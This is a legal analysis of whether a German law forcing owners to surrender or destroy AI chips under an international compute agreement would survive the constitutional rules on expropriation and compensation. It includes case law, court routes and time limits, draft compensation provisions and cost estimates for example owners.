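When a settlement rule is missing or too weak, the Constitutional Court can leave the law in force while parliament repairs it, as it did with the nuclear phase-out. But if a law takes title to chips without a proper compensation rule, the power to take them is invalid along with the rule on payment, so an owner who goes to court in time may be able to keep the chips.

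### Why the whole statute falls

If an expropriation statute has no compensation rule, or has one that fails to strike a fair balance, the whole statute is unconstitutional, not only the section on payment. The Constitutional Court held this in its order of 21 July 1955 and confirmed it in the dike judgment of 1968.

Suppose a chip surrender law offered $500 for a chip worth $20,000, and the Court struck down only that figure. The state could then take chips for nothing, which the linking clause forbids. Judges could prevent this by setting a price themselves, as they did under the Weimar constitution, but the clause requires the law itself to fix the compensation. The Court can therefore uphold the clause only by striking down the power to take chips as well.

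Other mistakes invalidate less of the law. Some of the Hamburg owners complained that the law covered dikes that no longer protected anyone from floods. The Court inspected the dikes and disagreed, but added that if the owners had been right, only those plots would have been excluded from the law. If a chip surrender law wrongly included graphics cards for gaming, the rest of it could likewise remain valid.

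The reach of "the whole statute" is less certain. Hamburg's act also amended the city's water law and created a new form of public ownership for future dikes. When the Court applied the sanction to the case, it said only that the conversion of the existing plots would be invalid if the rates were unconstitutional. It upheld the rates, so it did not have to decide whether the other provisions would also have been invalid. A chip surrender law would probably contain a register and an export ban as well. Parliament could protect these by putting the expropriation and its compensation rule in a separate act.

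### Automatic nullity or time to repair

In German law, an unconstitutional statute is normally void from the start, and the Constitutional Court merely declares this. It is debatable whether the Court should instead give parliament time to repair a breach of the linking clause, as it did with the missing settlement in the nuclear case.

The best argument for nullity is that the compensation rule is a condition of the taking. In the nuclear case, parliament had almost 19 months to repair the act, and its first attempt failed. If the same happened after an expropriation, the owners would meanwhile have neither their chips nor the money, and the state would have little reason to hurry. Without nullity, parliament could also leave out the price, collect the chips, and only then vote on what to pay. That would be too late for the clause's warning about the cost to influence the decision to take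 them.

However, voiding a law can be out of proportion to the mistake. If Hamburg's rates had been a few pfennigs too low, the city would have lost its title to the dike land a few years after the flood. Parliament can also breach the clause in good faith, for instance by wrongly assuming that surrendering chips for destruction is not an expropriation. If a court struck down such a law with immediate effect, Germany might be in breach of the international agreement.

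An owner's right to keep the property gives way to a right to its value only if the expropriation is constitutional, which it is not without a valid compensation rule. Supporters of repair would therefore be wrong to add that expropriated owners are entitled only to the value of their property, and that a late payment with interest gives them all they can ask for.

Treating the law as void is convincing if it has no compensation rule, or only a salvatory clause. It is harder to defend if parliament wrote a complete rule but set the rate slightly too low, because parliament has considered the cost and taken responsibility for it. The 1968 judgment treats both cases alike. The Court might leave a chip surrender law in force for a time if ending it suddenly would be dangerous, but a drafter should not rely on this.

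### The gravel extraction decision

The Federal Constitutional Court's gravel extraction decision of 15 July 1981 (BVerfGE 58, 300) settled what owners must do when a statute does not provide for compensation. According to the decision's Chinese edition, a firm north of Münster started digging for gravel in 1936 on two fields, one of them leased from a farmer, and dug deep enough to reach the groundwater. The site was in the protection zone of a waterworks owned by the town of Rheine.

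In February 1965 the firm applied for a permit to continue, which it needed under the new federal Water Resources Act. The authority took until October 1973 to refuse. Part of the site was only 120 metres from the wells, and the authority feared that pollution in the pit would reach the drinking water.

The firm filed an objection with the authorities and lost. It could then have asked an administrative court for the permit, but instead it sued the state of North Rhine-Westphalia for money in the civil courts, claiming that the refusal had expropriated its business and the land. The first two courts agreed that the state owed it money. On 13 July 1978 the Federal Court of Justice suspended the state's appeal and referred the Water Resources Act to the Constitutional Court, because it thought the Act went too far by giving landowners no right at all to use the groundwater under their land.

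The Constitutional Court found this question irrelevant to a claim for money. If the Act was a valid determination of content and limits, the firm had no claim under it. If it was an invalid one, the refusal was unlawful, but the firm still had no claim to compensation because an invalid restriction does not become an expropriation. The Court therefore asked instead whether the Act was really an expropriation law that lacked the compensation rule required by the linking clause.

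An owner's claim to compensation has to come from a statute. If the statute grants none, a civil court cannot award any, however unfair the result may seem.

An owner in this position has to challenge the taking itself before an administrative court. The court must check whether the statute contains a compensation rule. If there is none, it refers the statute to the Constitutional Court and annuls the expropriation order once the Constitutional Court has declared the statute void. If the administrative courts don't think the measure is an expropriation, the owner can file a constitutional complaint as a last resort.

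The owner cannot choose between the property and the money. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, an owner who lets the order become final also loses the claim for compensation. Pfeiffer's *Staatshaftung für Eigentumseingriffe*, a lawyer's outline of state liability for interference with property, calls the forbidden strategy *dulde und liquidiere*, roughly "put up with it and send the bill". The strategy had worked under the earlier case law of the Federal Court of Justice.

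The Court considered this burden reasonable because, in its view, the owner only has to check whether the statute provides for compensation. That somewhat understates the burden, since the owner may also have to judge whether the measure is an expropriation, and Germany's highest courts had disagreed for decades about what counts as one.

The Court excused the gravel firm for not suing earlier. In two judgments of 1973, the Federal Court of Justice had awarded compensation to landowners in the same position, so the firm could assume that a sufficient rule existed. This made the referral admissible, but the firm lost on the substance. The Court held that the Act determined the content of land ownership, which in principle ends where the groundwater begins. It also upheld the transitional rules, which let existing users continue for five years from March 1960, and longer if they had applied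 for a permit in time.

Suppose an agency orders a company to hand over 1,000 chips worth $20 million under a statute that does not mention payment. If the company delivers them and plans to sue for the $20 million later, it risks losing both the chips and the money. It can deliver them under protest, but it has to challenge the order within the time limit. If the statute had a valid compensation rule, the company could safely accept the taking and sue only over the amount.

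### What remains of judge-made liability

The civil courts still award compensation without a statute in some cases. In the early 1950s, the Federal Court of Justice created a claim for *enteignungsgleicher Eingriff*, an unlawful interference whose effect resembles that of an expropriation. A related claim covers the unintended side effects of lawful acts. The court at first derived the first claim from Article 14(3) by analogy, which was no longer possible after 1981. As Pfeiffer explains, the court now relies on the principle of sacrifice, an old rule of customary law under which the state compensates people who have to give up more than others for the common good.

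The claim now mainly helps owners who could not have prevented the loss in court. Pfeiffer gives the examples of an unlawfully caused flood, a delayed building permit, and an owner who learns only after the deadline, through no fault of their own, that a decision was unlawful. If an agency negligently caused a fire where it stored the chips, the chips' owners could perhaps use the claim. The Federal Court of Justice also helps owners when an authority misapplies a valid expropriation statute, by applying the statute's own compensation rule by analogy.

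Lege thinks much of this is unconstitutional, because judges are spending public money without authority from parliament. But the Constitutional Court can hardly stop it, because owners who win too much money do not complain, and the public bodies that have to pay cannot file a constitutional complaint. In 1977 several towns and districts tried after civil courts had ordered them to pay, and the Court dismissed their complaints, in Lege's reading with noticeable regret.

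This case law is unlikely to help chip owners much, even where it applies. In a 1996 case that Lege describes, a doctor bought a computed tomography scanner but could not use it profitably, because an authority unlawfully refused the approval needed to bill the health insurers. The Federal Court of Justice denied compensation because the refusal affected only the doctor's freedom to practise a profession, not the property. Yet the court does compensate landowners when an authority unlawfully refuses a building permit. Lege concludes that the court gives land special protection. A company with expensive chips and no permit to run them looks more like the doctor than the landowner.

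Judge-made liability cannot make a defective chip surrender law valid, because under the linking clause judges may not supply what parliament left out. In 1987 the Federal Court of Justice also refused to apply this liability to losses caused by an unconstitutional act of parliament, or by officials who merely carry out such an act (BGHZ 100, 136). An owner whose chips the state destroyed under a void law might therefore have no clear way to get compensation.

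### Routes to court and their time limits

The time limits in the table come from the general rules on administrative and constitutional proceedings, which a chip surrender law could partly change.

| Route | What the owner attacks | Time limit | How long it may take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action before an administrative court | The order to surrender the chips | One month after the owner receives the order, or the decision on an objection | Often more than a year |
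| Interim relief from that court | Immediate enforcement of the order | None of its own, but the order must not be final | Days to a few months |
| Referral under Article 100 | The statute | None, as the judge decides whether to refer | Three years in the gravel case |
| Constitutional complaint against the statute | The statute, including its compensation rule | One year after the statute enters into force | More than five years from law to judgment in the nuclear case |
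| Interim order from the Constitutional Court | The application of the statute until the Court decides | None of its own | Days to weeks in urgent cases |

The one-month limit is the most dangerous for owners. It becomes a year if the authority fails to tell the owner which remedies are available, but a careful agency will give that notice. An owner who misses the deadline is not helped by other owners' lawsuits. Under the Federal Constitutional Court Act, a final decision remains in place even if the Court later declares the underlying statute void, although the state may no longer enforce it. A company that had already delivered its chips under a final order could therefore fail to get them back, even if a competitor that sued in time succeeded. If the statute itself transferred title, there would be no order to become final, and a void statute would have transferred nothing.

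An administrative judge who has to refer the statute to the Constitutional Court can grant the owner interim relief first, if effective legal protection requires it and the relief does not anticipate the final decision (Constitutional Court, 1992, BVerfGE 86, 382). This would be the fastest route to protection for most chip owners.

A complaint directly against a statute is admissible only if the statute affects the owner individually, presently and directly. The nuclear operators met this condition because the 2011 act itself set the shutdown dates, so no authority had to issue an order. They also did not have to go to the administrative courts first. The Federal Constitutional Court pointed out that an administrative court could at most have examined whether the act was unconstitutional, and had no power to declare it so.

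If a law required owners to surrender chips only when an agency ordered them to, they could normally file a constitutional complaint directly against only its compensation rule. They would have one year from the law's entry into force, even if they had not yet received an order. Under the draft agreement's slower timetable, owners of the smallest clusters might first hear from the agency after that year had ended. They would then have to go through the administrative courts, and could file a constitutional complaint within one month of the last court's decision.

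Parliament has also decided which courts hear claims for a settlement, a question that once divided the highest courts. Lege notes that these claims now go to the administrative courts. An owner with one claim for a ban on use and another for a later taking might therefore have to sue in two different courts.

### Five years against 120 days

The nuclear phase-out act dates from 31 July 2011. E.ON filed its complaint that year, and RWE and Vattenfall followed in 2012. The Constitutional Court heard the parties on 15 and 16 March 2016 and gave judgment on 6 December, 1,955 days after the date of the act. That is about 16 times as long as the draft agreement's 120-day deadline, and the time between the hearing and the judgment alone was more than twice as long as the deadline.

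The reactors that lost their right to operate in August 2011 stayed shut throughout the litigation. For chip owners, the decision on interim relief would therefore usually matter most.

An owner who received an order on day 30 would have until about day 60 to sue, but waiting that long would leave the court only 60 days before the chips had to move. Applying for interim relief at once would be much safer. The court would consider how likely the owner is to win and weigh the owner's interest in keeping the chips against the public interest in immediate enforcement. If the statute plainly lacked a compensation rule, the owner would have a very good chance of getting relief.

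The Constitutional Court, by contrast, generally leaves the merits open when it decides on an interim order, unless the complaint is clearly inadmissible or unfounded. It compares two possible mistakes: refusing the order when the law later turns out to be unconstitutional, and granting it when the law is valid. The Court is very reluctant to suspend a statute, especially one that carries out an international obligation. An order lasts six months at most, and the Court can renew it only by a two-thirds majority. An order would need about ten renewals to last through a case as long as the nuclear one.

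The Court is most likely to grant an interim order against destroying the chips. If it refused and later struck down the law, nobody could restore the destroyed chips. If it granted the order and later upheld the law, the agency could still destroy the chips, provided they had been kept under guard. The same reasoning would support an order against selling the chips or sending them abroad.

Owners would find it harder to stop the delivery itself. The government would argue that the state can return stored chips, whereas chips left with their owners might disappear or train a prohibited AI system. This argument is weaker for chips than for land or gold, which keep their value. After five years in a warehouse, a chip may be worth only a small part of its original price, and a void law gives the owner no compensation for the difference. A sensible compromise would be to leave the chips in the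 owner's data centre, under seal or monitoring, until the Court decides.

### Which owners can sue

Under Article 19(3) of the Basic Law, domestic companies can rely on fundamental rights as far as the nature of the right permits, which it does for property. E.ON's nuclear subsidiary, whose ultimate parent was a listed company with widely held shares, could rely on the right to property without difficulty.

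German subsidiaries of foreign groups are normally in the same position, because the test is where the company actually has its centre of management, not who owns its shares. If an American cloud provider holds its chips through a GmbH run from Frankfurt, the GmbH can file a constitutional complaint. Since 2011 the Constitutional Court has also extended the protection to companies based in other EU states (BVerfGE 129, 78), so an Irish subsidiary with chips in Frankfurt could file one too.

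Companies from outside the EU that own their chips directly cannot rely on Article 14. In 2018 the Court refused to hear a complaint by the American law firm Jones Day because the firm was based outside the EU. Prosecutors had searched its Munich office in the Volkswagen emissions case. Such a company can still ask an administrative court to annul an order addressed to it. A judge who thinks the statute breaches the linking clause would probably have to refer the statute to the Court, since a void statute cannot support an order against anyone. The company could also apply to the European Court of Human Rights, because the European Convention protects the property of companies of any nationality.

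Vattenfall was a harder case, because the Swedish state owned the whole company through a chain of subsidiaries. Like German towns, private-law companies majority-owned by the German state cannot invoke the right to property. One reason is that the state cannot both owe fundamental rights and claim them. The Federal Constitutional Court found that this reason did not apply to Sweden, which has no duty to guarantee fundamental rights in Germany. Vattenfall also had no public powers there and acted like any other business.

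But the Court also saw an argument against Vattenfall, because fundamental rights are meant to protect people and no private individuals owned any part of the company. EU law decided the question in Vattenfall's favor. The company's Swedish parent had used its freedom of establishment, the right to set up a business in another member state, which also covers state-owned companies that operate for profit. Without a constitutional complaint, the subsidiary would have had no remedy against a statute that forced its plant to close, while its private competitors had one.

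The Court called this an exception, and it might not cover every chip surrender law. If an agency took the chips by order, a company owned by another EU state could challenge the order in the administrative courts, so it would have less need for a constitutional complaint. A German company owned by a state outside the EU, such as a data centre operator belonging to a Gulf sovereign wealth fund, would have an even weaker case for the exception, because it could not rely on the freedom of establishment.

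The dike case shows how strict the Bundesverfassungsgericht is with German public bodies. The Wilhelmsburg dike association, which owned several of the plots, argued that it had started as a union of private landowners and was defending its land rather than its public tasks. The Court dismissed the complaint as inadmissible. Universities can invoke the freedom of research, because that right protects the area of life their work belongs to, but this does not give them a right to property in their computers.

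Public owners can still benefit if someone else gets the law struck down. A state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can ask the Constitutional Court to review a statute without having lost anything themselves. If the Court declared the statute void, the agency could no longer use it to take anyone's chips, including a public university's.

JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, is far above the draft agreement's threshold. The research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich hosts and operates it, but its owner is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that buys Europe's largest public supercomputers. EuroHPC is neither a German company nor a business run for profit, so the reasoning in the Vattenfall case hardly applies to it, and it could probably not file a complaint based on Article 14. The research centre probably couldn't either if it owned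 JUPITER, because although it is a private-law company, it belongs to the federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia.

The EU's protocol on privileges and immunities, which also applies to EuroHPC, bars national authorities from using measures of constraint against EU property without permission from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A German agency could order a private company to surrender its chips, but for JUPITER the government would have to reach an agreement with the EU or get the court's permission.

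## A compensation chapter for a German chip surrender law

The draft provisions in this chapter are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them as a bill. They assume that Germany has joined an agreement like the one by Scher and colleagues and that a federal agency carries it out.

### Three designs

Parliament could leave title with the owners in every case and provide only settlements. It could have the state take title to every covered chip and pay compensation. Or it could combine the two, with settlements for owners who keep title and compensation for owners whose title the state takes.

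Suppose private owners in Germany hold covered chips worth €1 billion. Inspectors can monitor 90 per cent of them, but the government wants some of those, equal to 10 per cent of the total, for a public computing centre. The 10 per cent that inspectors can't monitor have to be destroyed, and their owners are paid three quarters of the market value. Moving costs and other losses are extra.

| Design | Payment for the chips | Main legal risk |
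| --- | --- | --- |
| Title stays with owners | €75 million | A measure turns out to be an expropriation, and the law has no compensation rule |
| State takes title to everything | €1 billion | The state takes chips that it could have monitored |
| Two tracks | €175 million, or €200 million with full value for destroyed chips | The law puts an owner on the wrong track |

Leaving title with the owners is the cheapest design and fits the draft agreement best. The government would then have to buy the chips for its computing centre from willing sellers. But one careless sentence could invalidate the law. For example, if the law let the agency lend surrendered chips to a university before destroying them, the state would be acquiring goods without a valid compensation rule.

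Taking title to every chip is simple to administer, since one payment rule covers all owners. But a generous payment does not make an unnecessary expropriation lawful, and under the draft agreement, monitored private ownership is sufficient for most chips. Taking title to all of them is therefore the most expensive design and probably also the easiest to challenge in court.

Two tracks are the best choice if the state needs some of the chips. The line between the tracks is hard to draw, above all for chips that owners surrender for destruction. Under the sample law, owners receive full market value for these chips, whatever their legal class. If a court later calls the surrender an expropriation, the law will already contain the required compensation rule, and market value always satisfies the Basic Law.

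In the example this costs up to €25 million more than paying three quarters. A clear rule that paid three quarters might also be upheld, because parliament may set compensation below market value. The state would lose only if a court found an expropriation and considered the rate too low. If the chance of that were 10 per cent, the extra €25 million would be worth paying as long as a void law would do the state more than €250 million of damage. That damage is hard to put in euros, since it includes breaking an international agreement. I still expect most finance ministries to pay the extra amount, because it is small compared with the other payments.

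### Sample provisions

> **Section 1. Measures.** (1) The agency may order the owner of a covered chip cluster (a) to move the chips to a monitored facility and keep title, (b) to stop using them, (c) to destroy them on site under supervision, (d) to deliver them to the agency, which must destroy them within 30 days and may not use them, or (e) to transfer title to the Federation.
> (2) Orders under (a) to (c) determine the content and limits of property. Orders under (e) expropriate the owner. The Federation pays for orders under (d) as it does for an expropriation.
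> (3) The agency must choose the mildest sufficient measure and give its reasons. Before it takes title under (e), it must offer to buy the chips at the price in section 3.
> (4) Orders under (d) and (e) must list each chip by serial number and state who receives it and when.

This section serves the linking clause's warning function because parliament has to decide what the state may take. The section also keeps expropriation a last resort. The labels in paragraph 2 do not bind the courts.

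Paragraphs 3 and 4 follow section 23a of the Energy Security Act, in the version published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. That section lets a ministry take movable goods that a company needs to build gas pipelines. The company must first have seriously tried to buy them on reasonable terms, and the order must name the goods, the recipient and the time of transfer.

> **Section 2. Form of payment.** The Federation pays in euros. At the owner's request, the agency may instead grant computing time of the same value, priced at the average market rent of the previous three months.

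This fixes the "type" of compensation. Few owners would choose computing time for long-term use. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a rent of $2.82 an hour for an H100, so $20,000 for a chip would buy about 7,100 hours, or less than ten months of continuous use. Computing time could still help a company that cannot find other hardware quickly.

> **Section 3. Standard and date.** (1) The owner receives the market value of the chips on the day of delivery.
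> (2) The Schedule to this Act lists a rate for each common model, by memory, form factor and condition. Each rate is the median price of completed sales in the European Union in the six months before [reference date]. The agency adds missing models by the same method.
> (3) The agency values chips individually if they are not in the Schedule, or if the owner shows that they are worth at least 10 per cent more than the rate.
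> (4) The agency disregards any effect that the agreement, this Act or other states' measures under the agreement have had on prices.
> (5) If delivery takes place more than 12 months after the reference date, the agency adjusts the rate to later sale prices for the same model outside the member states.

This fixes the "extent" of compensation, because the agency only has to establish facts and calculate the amount. Paying market value also meets the fair-balance requirement.

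The statute has to name the kind of price because published figures differ so much. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, by HOBI, a company that handles retired IT equipment, reports $15,000 to $20,000 per chip, somewhat below the resale range used earlier for 1,000 H100s. Completed sales should become easier to find, since a marketplace for used H100s and A100s opened in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026).

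Paragraph 5 contains no fixed monthly reduction because the evidence on how old chips' prices change conflicts. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's CITP, argues that new generations push down the price of old chips every 12 to 18 months. But a Barkr index that compares prices for the same models over time rose from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026.

The Energy Security Act uses a different standard for fuel and other energy goods. The owner receives what they spent on buying or producing the goods, plus financing costs. Market value applies only where fairness in the individual case requires it, for example because the purchase was long ago. This may work for gas bought last month, but companies keep chips for years, so the market-value exception would usually apply.

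> **Section 4. Consequential loss.** (1) The owner also receives the cost of dismantling and transport, the loss in value of racks, cooling and cables that have no other use, and unavoidable fixed costs of the affected business for up to six months.
> (2) The Federation does not pay for lost profit. The agency deducts financial advantages that the owner gains from the measure.

This is part of the fair balance, because the owner can lose more than the price of the chips, and the six-month limit protects the public budget.

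> **Section 5. Debtor and due date.** The Federation owes all payments under this Act, whoever receives the chips. Compensation falls due at the end of the day of delivery and bears interest from then on at one percentage point above the base rate.

The Basic Law does not say who must pay or when, but this section lets the owner rely on being paid the value of the property. The due date and interest rate come from section 21 of the Energy Security Act.

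Section 21 also limits compensation to those who can invoke Article 14, a restriction that a drafter should not copy without thinking. In a chip law, it would exclude public universities, as well as any American company that owned its hardware in Germany directly, unless a treaty protected the company. The sample law compensates both, which costs more but avoids disputes with trading partners and shortfalls in research budgets.

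> **Section 6. Advance payment.** (1) The agency pays 80 per cent of the scheduled rate no later than the day of delivery.
> (2) Within seven days of the owner's application, the agency states which documents are missing. It fixes the final amount within 21 days of receiving them.

The Basic Law does not expressly require an advance, but a payment that arrives too late to save a small company would hardly strike a fair balance. The 21 days come from the Energy Security Act's rule on stored gas. Under that rule, the period starts only when the owner's evidence is complete, so an authority could delay the start by asking for more evidence, which the seven-day limit is meant to prevent.

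> **Section 7. Exceptions and settlements.** (1) Before it orders a move, a halt or destruction, the agency examines whether a later date, supervised use or a sale to a monitored facility would be enough.
> (2) For a move, the Federation pays for transport, lost computing time at market rent, and additional hosting costs in the first year.
> (3) If a halt lasts longer than 90 days, the owner receives three quarters of the resulting fall in the chips' value.
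> (4) For chips destroyed on site, the owner receives the amounts in sections 3 and 4.
> (5) If a loss that this Act does not otherwise cover threatens the owner's economic existence, the Federation pays what is necessary to avert that threat.
> (6) For chips ordered after [day the bill was introduced], payments under paragraphs 3 and 4 may not exceed the purchase price.
> (7) When the agency imposes a burden, it decides in the same order whether the owner is entitled to a settlement.

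This section meets the three requirements of the 1999 monument decision, mainly through paragraphs 1 and 7.

Paragraph 5 resembles the hardship rule in section 12 of the Energy Security Act. Paragraph 5 is vague, but it only supplements the specific rules before it. The purchase-price limit in paragraph 6 is milder than refusing late buyers any settlement, but it still discourages speculation.

> **Section 8. Return of chips.** (1) If the agreement fails or ends, or the Federation no longer needs the chips, the agency offers them to the former owner. It may instead offer other chips of the same model and condition.
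> (2) The owner has three months to accept and pays the current value, but no more than the compensation received.
> (3) If the agreement never entered into force, the Federation also pays for losses from the interruption that the compensation did not cover.

This implements the former owner's right to recover property if the purpose of the expropriation fails, and goes further by also covering an agreement that worked for a while before failing.

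Under the Energy Security Act, if a court declares an expropriation of company shares invalid, the former owner has one month to demand the shares back and must repay the whole compensation to get them. That would be a bad deal for an owner whose chips have lost most of their value. Hamburg's dike law is a better model for paragraph 3 because, as the Bundesverfassungsgericht recorded, it paid owners for disadvantages they suffered while they were temporarily without their land.

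> **Section 9. Disputes.** (1) The ordinary courts decide disputes over the amount of compensation, including payments for chips delivered for destruction. The owner has three months to sue.
> (2) The administrative courts decide whether an order is lawful and hear disputes over settlements under section 7.
> (3) An owner who accepts a payment may still challenge the order within the normal time limit.

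Paragraph 1 provides the access to the ordinary courts that Article 14(3) guarantees. The Energy Security Act sends disputes over expropriated shares directly to the Federal Court of Justice, with no appeal. This is quick and satisfies the wording of Article 14(3), since that court is an ordinary court, but it would be poorly suited to disputes over the condition of a used server. A few specialised regional courts would serve chip owners better.

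### Two versions that fail

Suppose the ministry shortens sections 2 to 6 to one sentence:

> If a measure under this Act constitutes an expropriation, the Federation pays appropriate compensation.

This salvatory clause fails the first time the agency orders an owner to transfer title. Such an order is plainly an expropriation, but the statute sets no standard for compensation. The power to take the chips would therefore be void, even if the agency had offered every owner a generous price.

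Section 17 of the Energy Security Act, which lets the government put an energy company under temporary trusteeship, contains a similar sentence. It gives the owner an "appropriate" settlement if the trusteeship's effects go beyond the social obligation of property. This sentence is safer because the shares stay with their owners, so the linking clause does not apply. It still fits poorly with the monument decision, because the owner can apply for the settlement only after the trusteeship has ended.

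The other failed version looks more careful:

> The Federation pays compensation in money. The federal government determines the standard and the valuation date by regulation.

Parliament has settled the type of compensation here, but not the extent. A later government regulation granting full market value would not fix the defect, because the linking clause requires the statute itself to contain the standard.

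A regulation on compensation is harmless under the Energy Security Act because section 23 allows the government to issue further rules only within the limits of section 21, which already prescribes compensation in money at market value. The Bundestag must also approve the regulation, but the law treats approval as given if the Bundestag does not deal with the matter within three sitting weeks. Adding such an approval rule would probably not save the failed version, because silence is poor evidence that members considered the cost.

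In the sample law, the agency may add a new model to the Schedule because section 3 specifies which sales to use and how to calculate the rate.

### A start-up with 24 H100s

Suppose a start-up has three servers with eight H100s each, worth about $480,000 at $20,000 per chip, and the agency orders it to move the servers to a monitored data centre. The start-up keeps title and remote access, so the order is a determination of the content and limits of property rather than an expropriation, and the state does not owe the $480,000.

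If the move takes two weeks, the start-up loses 8,064 hours of computing time, worth about $22,700 at $2.82 an hour. Transport and installation might cost another $10,000, a figure assumed here for illustration. The Federation would owe about $33,000, or 7 per cent of the chips' value, plus a year's extra hosting costs. Paying this would protect against complaints of unequal treatment at low cost.

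The agency would also have to consider a milder option, in which the start-up sells one server to a monitored facility and keeps 16 H100s, which is not above the threshold. But Scher and colleagues forbid breaking up clusters to escape the rules, and it is unclear whether that ban covers an open, registered sale. In the negotiations, Germany should try to have such sales expressly allowed.

### A data centre in Munich

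Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Munich is the right size for an example. It runs nearly 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to GTAI's *Giant Data Center Up and Running in Munich* (2026). Suppose Telekom owns the hardware, and the government takes title to the GPUs and their servers to turn the facility into a public computing centre. This is an expropriation. Telekom can rely on Article 14 because the German state owns only a minority of its shares.

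Deutsche Telekom lists DGX B200 systems and RTX PRO servers but does not give the proportions. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites a price of $400,000 to $500,000 for a new server with eight B200s. If all 10,000 GPUs were B200s, there would be 1,250 such servers, worth $500 million to $625 million. RTX PRO hardware is cheaper, so the lowest estimate in the table assumes that it makes up half of the GPUs and costs a quarter as much per GPU. The conversion uses the rate of $1.15 to the euro from *Nvidia, Deutsche Telekom strike €1B partnership for a data center in Munich* (Iyer, 2025).

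| Assumption | Hardware | With six months of fixed costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All B200s, at $500,000 per server | €540 million | €590 million |
| All B200s, at $400,000 per server | €435 million | €480 million |
| Half B200s, at $400,000 per server | €270 million | €320 million |

Telekom's fixed costs are not public, so the last column uses rental income as a rough substitute. Converge Digest reported at the launch that customers were using more than a third of the capacity. At SemiAnalysis's figure of $3.68 an hour to rent a B200, a third of 10,000 GPUs would earn about $9 million a month, or €47 million in six months.

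The total for the budget is therefore between €320 million and €590 million. The prices are for new equipment, so the market value is probably lower. The whole project cost €1 billion, according to Converge Digest's *Deutsche Telekom Looks to NVIDIA for €1B Industrial AI Cloud* (2025), but that presumably includes much that the state would not take. If the government wanted to run the GPUs where they are, it would also have to pay for the halls and the power connection.

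Paying for every AI chip in Germany would cost perhaps three times as much as paying for those at the Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA site. Weber (2025), in *Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA to Build One of Europe's Largest AI Factories*, writes that the site increases the country's AI computing power by up to 50 per cent. If the increase was exactly 50 per cent, the site provides a third of the total, and all the hardware would be worth about €0.8 billion to €1.6 billion. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because older chips cost a different amount per unit of computing power, companies have bought more since, and some of the hardware belongs to public bodies.

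The government would still have to explain why monitoring was not enough. If the only purpose were to prevent dangerous training runs, Telekom would have a good chance of getting the order annulled, and the €590 million would not help the government.

### An owner whose chips are destroyed on site

Suppose another company in Germany has violated the agreement, and the Executive Council requires the country to give up some of its hardware. The agency orders an engineering firm that did nothing wrong to destroy its 200 older H100s in its own server room. The firm receives the settlement in section 7(4), although the order is not an expropriation.

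Twenty of the chips no longer work, but they still count under the draft agreement, so the Schedule should include a rate for them. If the state paid $17,500 for a working chip, the middle of HOBI's range, and an assumed tenth of that for a broken one, the firm would receive $3,185,000. Paying three quarters of that total would save the state about $800,000, but the firm would then receive less than a firm that had delivered identical chips to the agency for destruction.

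The firm could also challenge the order itself. A cluster of 200 chips would normally be moved to a monitored facility, so the agency would have to show why the Executive Council's demand did not allow this. It would also have to explain why it chose this firm's chips rather than those of the company that broke the rules.

### When the threshold changes

The agreement's threshold could fall from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents. A company with 12 H100s, worth about $240,000, would then own a covered chip cluster. The payment rule has to include such owners from the beginning.

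A drafter could easily get this wrong by letting the agency take chips from any cluster above "the threshold in the agreement" but promising compensation only to owners of "more than 16 H100-equivalents". The two provisions would cover the same clusters on the day parliament voted. After the threshold fell, the agency could take the 12 chips without paying, and the law would no longer fix compensation for every expropriation it allowed. The sample law avoids this mismatch because section 3 requires compensation for each chip, whatever the size of the cluster.

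Scher and colleagues also set a separate memory limit, currently 1,280 gigabytes, which makes the problem less obvious. If both limits were halved, a server with eight H100s would be exactly at the new limits and would not be covered. A server with eight H200s would be covered because it has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, though it has the same number of chips. A Schedule that lists rates by model and memory can deal with both.

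Parliament should also decide how a lower threshold takes effect in Germany. The head of the Technical Body can lower it immediately for 30 days, but it might then go back up. If German law followed every change automatically, an international official could extend a power to expropriate to thousands of owners whom parliament had never considered. One more provision could prevent this:

> **Section 10. Changes to the threshold.** (1) If the Technical Body lowers the threshold temporarily, the agency may require the additional owners to register their chips and may prohibit sales and relocation for up to 30 days.
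> (2) Once the Executive Council has confirmed the change, the federal government may apply it by regulation, down to 8 H100-equivalents. A threshold below that requires an amendment to this Act.
> (3) All payment rules in this Act apply to the additional owners. For them, the date in section 7(6) is the day the Technical Body announced the change.

This lets parliament decide who may lose property and estimate, before it votes, the cost of a threshold as low as 8 H100-equivalents. The separate date in paragraph 3 protects a company that bought 12 chips when the law still allowed it to keep them unmonitored.
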